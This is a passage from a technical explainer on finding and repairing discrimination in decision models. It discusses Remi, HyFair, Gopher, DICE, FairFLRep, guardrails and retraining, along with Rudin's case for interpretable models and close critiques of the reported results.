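whose counterpart belongs to the ethnic group and has a rank between 17.85 and 22.95. Our applicant with rank 16 and 13 years of experience matches it. The rule also shows why the decision changes, since it includes both the ethnicity and the higher rank of the counterpart.

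The tree needs this many rules because it tests one feature at a time, so each leaf is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. To fit inside the band, a rectangle's highest experience can't exceed its lowest rank, and its highest rank can't exceed its lowest experience by more than 5. Its width and height therefore add up to at most 5, and the largest rectangle that fits is a square with sides of 2.5. The best rule's rectangle measures 2.65 by 2.85, which is slightly too large, so two corners stick out of the band, making up less than 1% of the rectangle's area.

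A row of these squares, one for every 2.5 years of experience, covers only half of the band and leaves triangular gaps on both sides. The largest square that fits in each gap covers half of it and leaves two smaller gaps. Each further round therefore halves the uncovered area but doubles the number of new rectangles:

| Rectangles per 2.5 years of experience | Share of the band covered |
|---|---|
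| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 7 | 87.5% |
| 15 | 94% |
| 31 | 97% |

Remi needs somewhat fewer rules, because it only has to separate the applicants in its data and its rectangles can stick out a little. But the applicants' experience spans many of these 2.5-year stretches, so any tree of this kind would still need dozens of rules.

The number of rules therefore depends more on the features available to the tree than on the complexity of the discrimination. The hiring program calculates experience minus rank. If the tree had this score as a feature, two rules would be enough, leaving aside the top colleges. One would match applicants outside the group with a score above −5 and at most 0, and the other would match applicants inside it with a score above −10 and at most −5. An engineer who gets dozens of narrow rules about the same two features should try adding their difference or ratio as a feature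 before concluding that the model's behaviour is complicated.

### A recidivism rule that matches the code

PG2 gives a much simpler result. Remi found one rule with two conditions that captures all 206 cases and has 100% confidence:

age ≤ 20.5 and prior offences ≤ 3.5

We can check it against the original program, which comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It is a rule list, which applies the first line that fits:

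1. If the defendant is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Sex appears only in the first line, which predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. A woman of the same age passes to the third line, which predicts an arrest only if she has more than three prior offences. Changing sex therefore changes the prediction only for people aged 18 to 20 with at most three prior offences. Because ages and offences are whole numbers, Remi's rule describes the same people, except that it has no lower age limit. This would matter only if the data included defendants under 18.

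Here the discriminatory region is a single rectangle, which a tree can describe exactly. But Remi's rule doesn't mention sex or show who is worse off. It covers both young women and young men, although the program predicts arrest only for the men. An engineer who passes the rule on should add that detail.

### What an interpretable model makes visible

Rudin published this rule list as part of an argument that, for important decisions, we should use a model people can read instead of using Remi or any other tool to explain a complicated one.

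She reports that readable models often predict about as well as black-box models when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, even though COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) likewise finds no clear advantage in accuracy for black-box models in predicting reoffending.

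Rudin also argues that explanations of a black box can be wrong. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user may not know when. Even an explanation that predicts every decision correctly can rely on the wrong features. She says ProPublica's explanation of COMPAS relied on the wrong features. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, then concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the approximation could have used race in place of a more complicated dependence on those two.

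This objection applies fully to a tree that imitates decisions, but less to Remi. Remi labels each pair by running the model itself on both members, so each label is correct if the counterfactual is. Only the summary is approximate, and an engineer can check whether it is right about a particular person by running the model twice.

Complexity can also cause unfairness. Rudin points out that if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of 130-entry forms will contain an error. Two identical defendants can then get different scores because of a typing error. A pair test that changes only a protected attribute would not detect this.

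Rudin's further claim, that bias is easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model, holds for PG2. Anyone can see "male" in the first line, and no search or decision tree is needed to find it. But the discrimination is still there, and the learning algorithm put it there. CORELS, which produced the list, looks for the rule list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

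If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. The formula doesn't penalise a rule for using a person's sex. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) adds fairness constraints to CORELS so that it searches for lists that are both fair and accurate.

Seeing the fault also helps people see the options for repairing it. Deleting the words "and male" would remove all 206 discriminatory cases, but the program would then predict an arrest for young women with few offences. Deleting the whole first line would also remove all 206 cases, and the program would stop predicting an arrest for young men with few offences. People can discuss which repair is better without knowing any machine learning.

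Rudin's claim is weaker in cases like the hiring program. The program's decision code is as short as the rule list, but someone who read only that code would find nothing wrong, because the discrimination depends on how ethnicity affects college rank. The same could be true of the prior offences in PG2 if the police arrest members of one race more often for the same behaviour. An interpretable model shows which features it uses, but people still have to know which of them are proxies.

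Rudin proposes that regulators should forbid black boxes for some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She acknowledges obstacles to adopting interpretable models. Companies can charge for the use of a secret model, and finding a good interpretable one takes expertise and a lot of computation. While these obstacles remain, some engineers will have to explain black boxes.

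### Hundreds of rules for one network

When Akash and colleagues applied Remi to neural networks, they had no code to compare the rules with. They report the rules for 12 networks trained on Adult Census, using discriminatory cases that ExpGA had found. Remi typically produced 430 to 500 rules per network, averaging 14 to 18 conditions each. The average confidence was about 85%, and together the rules covered 41% to 84% of the cases.

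The averages hide large differences between rules. In six of the 12 networks, a single rule covered more than half of all the cases.

| Network | Number of rules | Coverage of all rules | Conditions in best rule | Coverage of best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC4 | 436 | 70% | 2 | 58% |
| AC10 | 441 | 84% | 5 | 70% |
| AC12 | 443 | 75% | 2 | 57% |
| AC7 | 469 | 68% | 2 | 17% |
| AC9 | 449 | 41% | 2 | 10% |

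For AC4, the best rule alone is a good summary. It has two conditions and covers 10,738 cases with 100% confidence. The other 435 rules add 3,126 cases, or about seven each. A rule with 15 conditions that describes seven people is hardly shorter than a list of those people.

AC9 has no such rule. Its 449 rules average 17 conditions each, or more than 7,600 in total, and still miss most of the known cases. The network has 12 neurons. If each took all 13 features of a record as input, there would be 156 weights, so the explanation is many times longer than the model. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, which would make even one average rule too long.

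A complete set of rules can still be useful to a computer, which can easily check 450 rules before releasing a decision. A person needs a different selection, so the engineer could sort the rules by coverage, keep those with few conditions, and report how many cases the remaining rules don't cover. For AC4 this would give a useful explanation, and for AC9 it would at least show that Remi had not found a useful explanation.

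Even the short rules need checking. Because ExpGA is a guided search, a rule that covers 58% of the cases it finds may cover a much smaller share of the real people affected. The tree may also learn to recognise artificial records. If most of the unfair examples come from ExpGA and most of the fair ones come from the census, a feature value that is common in ExpGA's records but rare among real people would separate the two labels well and produce a short, high-confidence rule that had little to do with discrimination. To check for this, an engineer could take real records that match the rule, change the protected attributes, and see how often the decision changes.

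### Explaining the most severe cases

HyFair, which Akash and colleagues present in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, explains a smaller part of the problem. It starts from a person with a very high k (many distinct outputs as the protected attributes vary) and looks for the conditions that make the network so sensitive there:

1. It makes small changes to the person's features to generate 5,000 neighbours.
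2. It calculates k for each neighbour.
3. It labels the 5% of neighbours with the highest k "high" and the rest "low".
4. It trains a decision tree to separate the two labels.
5. For each path that leads to a "high" leaf, it generates records that violate the path's conditions and calculates k for them too.
6. It keeps the path as a rule only if the average k is sufficiently higher for records that match the conditions than for records that violate them.

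The last two steps add a check that is missing from Remi. If k were high everywhere in the neighbourhood, a rule could describe severe cases accurately and still explain nothing. The records that violate the rule therefore serve somewhat like a control group. In AC1, an Adult Census network, records that matched HyFair's rule received 12.7 distinct outputs on average, compared with 1.1 for records that violated it, so the network treated the violating records almost the same whatever their sex, race and age.

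A record violates a rule with six conditions if it fails any one of them, so the check shows that the rule as a whole matters, but not that each condition does. Akash and colleagues also note that a decision tree may not reveal causal relationships.

One of HyFair's rules, for the network AC2, shows how a rule can include an irrelevant condition. Among other things, it requires that the person work between 39 and 64 hours a week, have a capital gain of at most $11,000, and come from the United States, Cambodia, England, Puerto Rico, Canada or Germany. These are the first six places in the dataset's own list of countries, and the four types of employer in the rule are also the first four in their list. The tree has probably treated the categories as numbers and cut each list at a convenient point. If so, the countries are grouped only by their position in the list, but a reader who took the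 rule literally might look for some other reason.

Akash and colleagues compared HyFair with LIME on 18 networks. They ran LIME on every version of the person and kept the features that its explanations had in common. They then changed these features one by one and measured how far k fell.

By their count, k fell further with HyFair than with LIME on 14 of the 18 networks. On three of those 14, the difference was only 0.1. A fourth, BM6, seems to be included because of an arithmetic error. LIME's features reduced k from 8 to 3 on that network, a fall of 5, but the table gives the fall as 2. HyFair's fall was 4.2. The two tests also differ, because HyFair compares whole groups of records and the test for LIME changes one feature of one person.

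Their other claims are stronger than their results. They write that HyFair's explanations cover more of the input space in all cases, but the two methods tie on four networks. They also write that HyFair rarely needs a longer explanation, but it needed more conditions than LIME on 10 of the 18. HyFair's rules are still short, at three to eight conditions, and on most networks they describe a region instead of a single person. They are shorter than Remi's partly because each explains only the area around an extreme case, so an engineer who wants to know how widely a network discriminates would still need Remi's longer list.

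## Tracing unfairness to training data and to neurons

A rule like Remi's or HyFair's describes the people a network discriminates against, but not how the network came to discriminate. Training turned past records into weights, so an engineer can look for the source in either. If certain records caused the discrimination, the engineer can correct or delete them and retrain the network. If a few weights cause most of it, changing only those may be enough.

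### Estimating the effect of deleting a record

The direct way to find out how much a group of training records contributes to unfairness is to delete the group, retrain the model and measure the unfairness again. There are usually far too many possible groups to do this for each one. *Influence functions*, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

The parameters of a trained model are a balance between the pulls of all its records, and deleting a record removes its pull. Let n be the number of records and L(z) the model's error on record z. Deleting z changes the parameters θ by about

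Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the slope of the error on z, which measures how hard the record was pulling. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average error, which measures how firmly the other records hold the parameters in place. If F is a measure of unfairness, such as the gap in approval rates, it changes by about

ΔF ≈ ∇F · Δθ

The simplest way to estimate the effect of deleting a group of records is to add up the estimates for its members. This ignores how each deletion changes the effect of the next. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a second-order estimate, which divides by the number of remaining records instead of by n and adds a correction if the curvature of the error differs between the deleted records and the whole dataset.

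To see the difference, suppose seven out of ten past borrowers repaid, and a model predicts a 0.7 chance of repayment for every new applicant.

| Deleted records | Simple sum | Second-order estimate | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One borrower who repaid | 0.67 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Five borrowers who repaid | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The simple sum is nearly right for one record but misses half of the change for five records. The second-order estimate is exact here only because the model is so simple. Both estimates assume that the error has a single lowest point, which is generally not true of neural networks.

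### Searching for the records behind a gap

Pradhan and colleagues built a tool, Gopher, that uses these estimates to explain a gap between groups. It looks for training records that share a short description and whose removal would reduce the gap. The *responsibility* of such a set is the share of the gap that disappears:

responsibility = (bias before − bias after) / bias before

Deleting a large part of the data may reduce the gap without explaining much, so Gopher divides the responsibility by the share of the training data that the description covers. It searches in four steps:

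1. It lists every description with a single condition, such as "aged 45 or over".
2. It combines descriptions that differ in only one condition to make longer ones.
3. It drops any description that covers less than a chosen share of the data, 5% in the main experiments, or whose responsibility is no higher than that of the two shorter descriptions it came from.
4. It ranks the rest by score and skips any that overlap too much with one already chosen.

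On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, the first result was women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the training data. When Pradhan and colleagues deleted these women's records and retrained a logistic regression, the gap in favourable predictions between older and younger customers fell by 55.2%. The next result was men aged 45 or over who had repaid all their credit on time. They made up 6.25% of the data, and deleting their records reduced the gap by 35.8%.

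Most of the older customers in these groups were labeled "low credit risk", so the model had learned to associate older age with low risk. Gopher's results don't show whether those labels were correct, because deleting accurate records of reliable older borrowers would also narrow the gap. A bank can check the labels against the customers' files.

Errors in the estimates affect which descriptions Gopher finds, but not those percentages, which come from retraining. On German Credit, the second-order estimates were close to the results of retraining, especially when a deletion barely changed the parameters. On a neural network trained on Adult Census, they greatly underestimated the real effect.

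This may have hidden the best explanation. In Adult Census, the income field has a known fault: it gives household income for married people, and more of the married people in the data are men. Deleting everyone who was married, about 47% of the data, removed almost all of the gap between men and women. Pradhan and colleagues explain that this description scored too low to make Gopher's top three. But a fall of nearly 100% divided by 47% gives a score of about 2, whereas the measured results for the top three give scores of 0.8 to 1.8. Gopher's estimate was probably too low for such a large group. Nobody would want to delete half the dataset, but the description "married people" would have led an engineer to the fault in the income field.

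The estimates do save time. Retraining this network after a single deletion took more than ten seconds, so testing 1,000 descriptions by retraining would have taken nearly three hours. Gopher tested them in 56 seconds, after about half an hour of preparation.

Gopher can also search for edits to the records that would reduce the gap without deleting any. In German Credit, changing the older women's age to under 45 and their sex to male reduced the gap by 42%. In Adult Census, changing the marital status of divorced, separated and widowed people aged 45 or over to married reduced the gap by 13.8%, slightly more than deleting their records did. These edits show which features matter, but using them as repairs would put false information into the training data. *On the Cause of Unfairness* also uses influence functions to estimate the effect of changing a record's group or label.

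### Changing the labels behind one prediction

Gopher explains a gap between groups, which is of limited use to one person who was refused. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) ask whether a single prediction would have been different if a few training labels had been different, for example if one past applicant marked "bad risk" had been marked "good risk". They call the altered training data a "counterfactual dataset". The person's own record stays the same, so this method can raise doubts about a prediction that passes the pair test.

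With 10,000 records and ten labels to change, there are about 10³³ possible datasets, so the method needs to guess which labels matter. It combines two rankings. The first pretends that the model is a linear regression, in which every prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = Σ zᵢ yᵢ

The size of zᵢ then measures how much label yᵢ matters to this person's prediction. The other ranking counts how many neurons in the real network are on for both the person and each training record, or off for both. The method averages the two rankings, changes the top-ranked label, retrains the network and checks the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, it tries other labels near the top, up to about 0.1% of the training data.

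| Dataset | Most labels changed | People tested | Predictions reversed | Reversed by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Student performance | 1 | 121 | 20 | 13 |
| German Credit | 1 | 182 | 38 | 17 |
| COMPAS | 4 | 200 | 27 | 10 |
| Credit card default | 18 | 200 | 18 | 5 |
| Bank Marketing | 19 | 200 | 24 | 9 |
| Adult Census | 28 | 200 | 44 | 15 |

For the three small datasets, Kim and colleagues also tried every eligible label. In German Credit, changing one label out of 600 could reverse the prediction for 38 of the 182 people, and the method found all 38.

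They had planned to compare their rankings with four versions of influence functions, but these took between about one hour and 70 hours per person on the student data. Retraining that network took a third of a second, and no student had more than 197 eligible labels, so retraining once for each label would take at most about a minute per student. For networks this small, retraining can be quicker than estimating its effect. Gopher saves time by doing the slow part of the calculation once and reusing the result for every description.

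For one defendant in COMPAS, the method reversed the prediction by changing two labels. One belonged to a defendant with an identical record, and the other to someone who differed only in having two fewer prior offences. The defendant whose prediction was reversed could ask how the court recorded those two cases.

But a prediction may reverse only because it was fragile, so a reversal doesn't prove that the original labels were wrong or biased. Random choices of label also reversed 17 predictions in German Credit, given several attempts per person. Kim and colleagues fixed the neural network's random starting weights so that only the labels varied. This ensures that the new labels caused the reversal in that training run, but a different random start might also have reversed the prediction with the original labels. An auditor could check this by retraining on the unchanged data from several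 random starts.

### Finding the neurons that carry protected information

An engineer who has a trained network but not its training data can only look inside the network. DICE, which ranks discriminatory cases by their number of distinct outputs, also searches for the neurons that produce them. It first chooses a layer. It runs each test case through the network with every combination of protected attributes, and measures how far apart the versions are at each layer. If δᵢ is the largest distance at layer i, and δ* is the largest at any earlier layer, the layer's score is

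ρᵢ = (δᵢ − δ*) / δ*

Suppose the largest distances in three successive layers are 2, 5 and 6. The second layer scores (5 − 2) / 2 = 1.5 and the third scores (6 − 5) / 5 = 0.2. DICE chooses the second layer because the difference between the versions grows most sharply there.

It then tests the neurons in that layer one at a time, first forcing the neuron on, at a fixed positive value, and counting the distinct outputs for each test case. Then it forces the neuron off, at about zero, and counts again. It considers only values that keep the network's accuracy within five percentage points of the original. The difference between the two average counts is the neuron's effect on discrimination.

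Monjezi and colleagues tested ten networks with six layers each. In the Adult Census network, DICE chose the second layer. Switching off neuron 15 in that layer reduced the average number of distinct outputs by 19.6%, and keeping neuron 19 on reduced it by 17.6%. The results for five of the networks were:

| Network | Distinct outputs: original | One neuron off | One neuron on | Accuracy: original | One neuron off | One neuron on |
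|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census | 22.68 | 18.22 | 18.68 | 88.2% | 85% | 85% |
| Bank Marketing | 5.95 | 4.32 | 3.16 | 92.3% | 90.1% | 89.3% |
| German Credit | 5.05 | 4.62 | 3.53 | 100% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| COMPAS | 5.19 | none found | 2.66 | 97.6% | none found | 97.1% |
| Student performance | 6.42 | 5.79 | 2.29 | 100% | 97% | 98% |

Across all ten networks, keeping a neuron on reduced the count by 5% to 64%. Switching one off reduced it by 6% to 27% in the seven networks where DICE found a suitable neuron. The repairs lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 4.4 percentage points. The original accuracies of 100% suggest that the researchers measured accuracy on data the networks had trained on, so the loss for new applicants could be different.

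Even after the repair, the Adult Census network gave the average test case about 18 different outputs depending on sex, race and age. The count can also fall without the network becoming less sensitive to those attributes. Suppose the last layer's sum in favour of approval is 2.0 for one version of an applicant and 2.4 for another. The probabilities of approval are then 88.1% and 91.7%, which DICE counts as distinct because they differ by more than 2.5 percentage points. If keeping the neuron switched on adds 1 to both sums, the probabilities become 95.3% and 96.8%. DICE counts these as the same, although the second version's sum is still 0.4 higher.

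Monjezi and colleagues suggest that a fault in the input layer would point to discrimination in the training data, and a fault in a later layer to the training process. DICE never located the fault in the input layer, and in seven of the ten networks it located the fault in the second layer. But a network that has faithfully learned discriminatory labels must also represent the discrimination somewhere in its later layers, so this result doesn't rule out the training data as the source. The researchers compare using DICE to pointing out suspicious fragments of code and say it isn't meant to supply explanations.

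### From suspicious weights to a repair

Several methods focus mainly on repair. Faire, an earlier tool by Li and colleagues for individual fairness in tabular data, uses the attribution method DeepLIFT to identify biased neurons, then modifies the network around them. NeuFair, by Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2024), searches for a set of neurons to switch off after training, to reduce a gap between groups while keeping the network accurate.

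Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025), in *FairFLRep*, work with individual weights instead of whole neurons. Their method also aims at group fairness. It examines only the weights that lead into the last layer, because these affect the decision most directly and there are fewer of them to search. For each weight it calculates two quantities:

- The *gradient loss* is how strongly the network's error depends on the weight.
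- The *forward impact* is how much the weight contributes to the output.

It calculates both separately for the disadvantaged and the favoured group, on data that the network did not see in training. For a network that predicts the protected attribute itself, such as sex from a photograph, it also separates the people whom the network classified wrongly from those it classified correctly. If g is either quantity, the weight's score is

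score = W₋ × g(wrong, disadvantaged) / [1 + g(wrong, favoured)] − W₊ × g(correct, disadvantaged) / [1 + g(correct, favoured)]

W₋ and W₊ measure how unequally the network's errors and successes fall on the two groups. In an example from Openja and colleagues, a network classifies five women and five men, and misclassifies three of the women and one of the men. Equal treatment would mean two errors in each group. The women have 1.5 times that number and the men have half of it, so W₋ is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. A similar calculation for the correct classifications gives W₊ = 2.

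Suppose the gradient loss of one weight is 0.8 for the misclassified women, 0.2 for the misclassified man, 0.3 for the other women and 0.5 for the other men. Its score is then 3 × 0.8 / 1.2 − 2 × 0.3 / 1.5 = 1.6. A high score means the weight is heavily involved in mistakes about women and much less in correct answers about them. The method marks a weight as suspicious unless some other weight scores higher on both gradient loss and forward impact. For networks that predict something else, such as income, it groups people by their true label instead of by whether the network was right.

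FairFLRep repairs the network with particle swarm optimisation. It creates 100 sets of new values for the suspicious weights and measures the gap between groups under each set. In each round, it moves every set towards the best values that set has had so far and the best values any set has had. It stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if ten rounds bring no improvement. The search minimises only the gap and ignores accuracy.

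Openja and colleagues tested FairFLRep on four photo datasets (FairFace, UTKFace, Labeled Faces in the Wild and CelebA) and four tabular datasets (Adult Census, COMPAS, student performance and a survey of medical spending). They ran each experiment 30 times with each of four measures of group fairness. On the tabular data, FairFLRep produced a smaller gap between groups than Arachne, a general tool for repairing networks, in 26 of 28 comparisons and never a larger one. Compared with retraining on extra discriminatory cases from LIMI, FairFLRep produced a smaller gap in 23 of 24 comparisons but was less accurate in 22.

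These comparisons provide little evidence about whether FairFLRep found the right weights, because the other tools also repair the network differently. To control for this, Openja and colleagues combined Arachne's way of choosing weights with FairFLRep's way of repairing them.

| Task | FairFLRep's gap smaller | No clear difference | FairFLRep's gap larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, predicting the protected attribute | 7 | 23 | 2 |
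| Photographs, with another protected attribute | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Tabular data | 18 | 9 | 1 |

FairFLRep's choice of weights worked better than Arachne's in 36 of the 84 comparisons and made no clear difference in 43, so it is better on average, particularly for tabular data. But if the repair often works equally well on weights chosen another way, its success is weak evidence that the chosen weights caused the problem. A comparison with randomly chosen weights would be an even more demanding test.

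### Reasons, repairs and masks

People can discuss "women aged 45 or over whom the bank marked as low risks" without knowing how the model works. A loan officer may remember how the bank assessed these women, and an auditor can compare the labels with repayment records. If the labels are wrong, they explain the unfairness, and the bank can correct them.

An explanation like "neuron 15 in the second layer" offers none of this. The number means nothing outside that network, and after retraining, a different neuron may do the same job. The explanation is useful to an engineer who needs a quick repair, or who bought the network from a company that won't release the training data. But the engineer couldn't use it to tell a refused applicant why the network had treated them differently.

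None of these experiments shows that changing the located part removes the cause of the unfairness. FairFLRep does not distinguish between weights that remove the bias and weights that offset it, because both close the gap. Such an offset is possible, since Begley and colleagues' corrected network still used sex but had almost no gap. Deleting records and retraining at least changes what the network learns, but the gap may shrink because the network has lost accurate information about one group.

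To test whether a repair removes the cause of unfairness or only hides it, researchers need a fault whose cause they already know. Pradhan and colleagues came closest to such a test when they planted malicious records in a training set. A standard tool for detecting unusual records found none of them. The researchers then grouped similar records into clusters and ranked the clusters by estimated influence. The top two contained almost 70% of the planted records. This is good evidence that influence estimates can locate a real cause, but the experiment did not test repair. A full test could reverse the labels of a few hundred women in a dataset, train a network on the altered data, repair it, and compare it with one trained on the original labels. If the repaired network had a small gap but still produced many more discriminatory pairs than the clean one, the repair would have hidden the fault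 without removing it.

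## Repairing a model with guardrails and retraining

An engineer can use a set of discriminatory rules to repair a model without looking inside it. A *guardrail* is a check that leaves the model unchanged but withholds or alters its decision when a case matches one of these rules. The engineer can also add the discriminatory pairs to the training data and retrain the model.

### How a guarded model works

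Let g(x) be 1 if the record x matches at least one rule, and 0 if it matches none. The guarded model F is

F(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 0

F(x) = no automatic decision if g(x) = 1

When the program withholds a decision, a person makes it. Akash and colleagues, who proposed this use of Remi's rules, also mention relabelling the case so that both members of the pair get the same outcome. For example, in PG2, the recidivism rule list, the program could predict no arrest for everyone aged 18 to 20 with at most three prior offences. Relabelling is quicker than human review, but somebody has to choose the outcome for everyone in the region. The experiments with Remi withhold the decision instead.

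A guardrail should treat both members of a pair alike. In PG2 it does, because only sex changes within a pair and the rule mentions only age and prior offences. In the hiring program, college rank changes along with ethnicity, so a rule could match our applicant with rank 16 but not the counterpart with rank 21. The counterpart would then be refused immediately, while the applicant waited for a person to decide. To prevent this, the engineer could build the counterpart of each new applicant and withhold the decision if either record matches.

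### Results on programs with known code

Akash and colleagues first tried the guardrails on the six small programs whose code they could read.

| Program | Unfair cases before | Unfair cases after | Fair cases withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG1, the hiring program | 2,250 | 2 | 2,670 |
| PG2, recidivism rules | 206 | 0 | 0 |
| PG3, another hiring program | 968 | 0 | 8 |
| PG4, PG3 after a repair | 582 | 0 | 5 |
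| PG5, recidivism score | 3,286 | 1,338 | 1,567 |
| PG6, recidivism score | 2,216 | 0 | 32 |

In four of the programs, the guardrail removed every known unfair case and withheld few or no fair ones. In the hiring program it removed nearly all the unfair cases, but it withheld more fair cases than unfair ones. It withheld about 4,900 of the 30,000 decisions, or one in six. Akash and colleagues explain that fair and unfair applicants can lie on either side of a narrow boundary, which is hard to trace with a tree's rectangles. But in the data from which Remi learned these rules, about 99% of the cases they flagged were discriminatory, so one would expect the guardrail to withhold only about 20 fair cases. Akash and colleagues don't explain why it withheld so many more.

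In PG5, which decides partly by a random draw, the guardrail withheld about half of all decisions. Its rules left 1,338 unfair cases, only slightly better than the roughly 1,610 that would have remained if it had withheld the same number of decisions at random. Among the people the program still judged automatically, the share of unfair cases fell from 48% to 39%.

### Results on neural networks

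Akash and colleagues then tested guardrails on 20 neural networks. The guardrails reduced the number of unfair cases generated by Themis, the random sampler, by 42–56% in the Adult Census networks and by 61–69% in the Bank Marketing networks. In the first Adult network, AC1, the guardrail prevented 3,062 unfair outputs but also withheld 1,323 fair cases. To build each guardrail, the search for unfair cases ran for up to an hour, and the remaining steps took less than 30 seconds.

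For the Adult networks, the researchers also used cases from the guided searches ExpGA and LIMI. The reductions were much larger with these cases, but roughly 4,000 cases remained whichever search they used. The results for AC12 are typical.

| Source of the cases | Before | After | Reduction | Fair cases withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 7,667 | 3,972 | 48% | 1,580 |
| ExpGA | 23,401 | 4,209 | 82% | 1,432 |
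| LIMI | 74,169 | 3,927 | 95% | 2,898 |

Akash and colleagues suggest that the larger collections of cases produced more precise rules. If so, fewer cases should have remained, but the number hardly changed.

The researchers define the "after" figure only as the number of unfair cases after mitigation. It is probably not the number of original cases that match no rule. In AC9, the rules covered 41% of ExpGA's 20,006 cases, which would leave about 11,800, but the reported figure is 3,776. They may have counted the remaining cases in a different set of records, such as a fixed test set. If so, the percentages compare two different sets, and a search that finds more cases at the start will produce a larger reduction even if the guardrail is no better.

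The accuracy figures are also unclear. AC1 has an accuracy of 85% both with and without the guardrail, but Akash and colleagues do not say how they count withheld decisions. They can't be counting them as errors, because the guarded PG5 withholds half of its decisions and still has a reported accuracy of 100%.

The choice can make a large difference. Suppose a model is right about 850 of 1,000 people, and a guardrail withholds 200 decisions, of which 150 would have been right. We could report any of three accuracies:

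- 85%, if we count what the model would have decided in the withheld cases;
- 87.5%, if we leave those cases out, since the model is right about 700 of the other 800 people;
- 70%, if we count only correct automatic decisions, as a share of all 1,000 people.

A lender considering a guardrail needs to know both how accurate the automatic decisions are and what share of decisions the guardrail withholds.

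### Why retraining can fail

The usual way to retrain a model is to search for discriminatory pairs, give both members of each pair the same label, add the pairs to the training data and train again. This is meant to teach the model to ignore the protected attribute.

A retrained model may learn to treat the known pairs equally but discriminate against other people. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least 50 points, and a network gives women 4 points fewer than otherwise identical men. The network then refuses women who would score 50 to 53 as men. If retraining adds 4 points to everyone's score, both these women and identical men get the loan, and every known pair passes the test. But the network still gives women 4 points fewer, so it now discriminates against women who would have scored 46 to 49 as men before retraining.

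Records from a search are also hard to label, because most are made up and nobody knows whether the person described would have repaid a loan. Thousands of badly labelled or unrealistic records can outweigh the real ones in training.

Akash and colleagues retrained the 20 networks on cases from Themis, and the reported number of unfair cases rose in 15 of them. In the 12 Adult networks, that number rose in three after retraining on cases from ExpGA and in none after retraining on cases from LIMI.

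Some retrained networks stopped predicting one of the two classes. The *F1 score* combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds, and is zero if the model never correctly predicts a positive case. In the Adult data, a positive case is a person with a high income. Five of the retrained Adult networks had an F1 score of 0.00 and an accuracy of 76%, which a network can get by predicting a low income for everybody. The Bank Marketing network BM5 apparently predicted that nearly every client would take out a deposit. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 15%, about what such predictions would produce.

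These failures also cast doubt on the counts of unfair cases. A network that gives everyone the same answer can't have any discriminatory pairs, but four of the five failed Adult networks are reported to have 11,208 or 11,209 unfair cases. The 45,222 complete records in Adult Census include 11,208 people with high incomes, and a network that predicts a low income for everybody is wrong about all of them. The "after" column may therefore count wrong predictions instead of discriminatory pairs, at least for these networks. Finding out whether this affects the other results would require checking the code.

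### Searching again after each repair

The experiments with HyFair give clearer evidence, because Akash and colleagues ran its annealing search again after each repair. They compared four versions of each of 18 networks: the original, the original with HyFair's rules as a guardrail, a retrained network, and a retrained network with the guardrail. The table shows the average number of unfair cases the search found in seven of the networks.

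| Network | Original | Original with rules | Retrained | Retrained with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 1,927 | 2,316 | 1,172 | 1,113 |
| AC2 | 2,245 | 955 | 1,244 | 836 |
| AC3 | 1,794 | 82 | 2,230 | 1,891 |
| AC8 | 2,072 | 857 | 3,089 | 3,135 |
| AC12 | 1,662 | 7 | 1,483 | 1,112 |
| BM1 | 5,358 | 22 | 336 | 137 |
| BM2 | 730 | 727 | 2,169 | 751 |

The rules alone reduced the number of cases by more than a third in 16 of the 18 networks. Retraining alone increased the number in six. For AC2, combining retraining with the rules worked best, leaving 836 cases according to the table in Akash and colleagues' paper. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a different figure for this network, a fall from 2,245 to 769.6 cases. Both figures mean a reduction of more than 60%.

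In AC1, the search found more unfair cases after the researchers added the rules, although a guardrail doesn't change any of the network's outputs. HyFair's rules describe the most severe cases, so once the guardrail blocked those, the search may have spent more time among milder ones. The researchers don't report how many fair cases the rules blocked. A guardrail that blocked nearly every case would also leave very few unfair ones, so results like the fall from 5,358 to 22 in BM1 are hard to judge.

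Retraining sometimes made the worst cases more severe. In AC8, the largest number of distinct outputs for one person rose from about 17 to 20, and the number of cases at the maximum rose from about 9 to 1,255. Akash and colleagues think retraining created new weaknesses, which would need another round of searching and new rules.

### Penalising the difference directly

Quan and colleagues propose a repair that needs neither rules nor discovered pairs. They take the fitness score from their search tool, GRFT, which measures how far a record's output differs from those of its counterfactuals, and add it to what the network tries to minimise in training:

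loss = classification error + λ Σ fitness(x)

The sum runs over the original training records, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for unequal treatment. Quan and colleagues set it to 1. The penalty depends only on the difference between two outputs, so nobody has to decide which one is right.

The paper compares the result with two kinds of retraining, one on discovered cases and one on copies of the training records with the protected attribute changed. The table shows how many unfair cases GRFT found in each network. The last dataset, LSAC, contains records of American law students.

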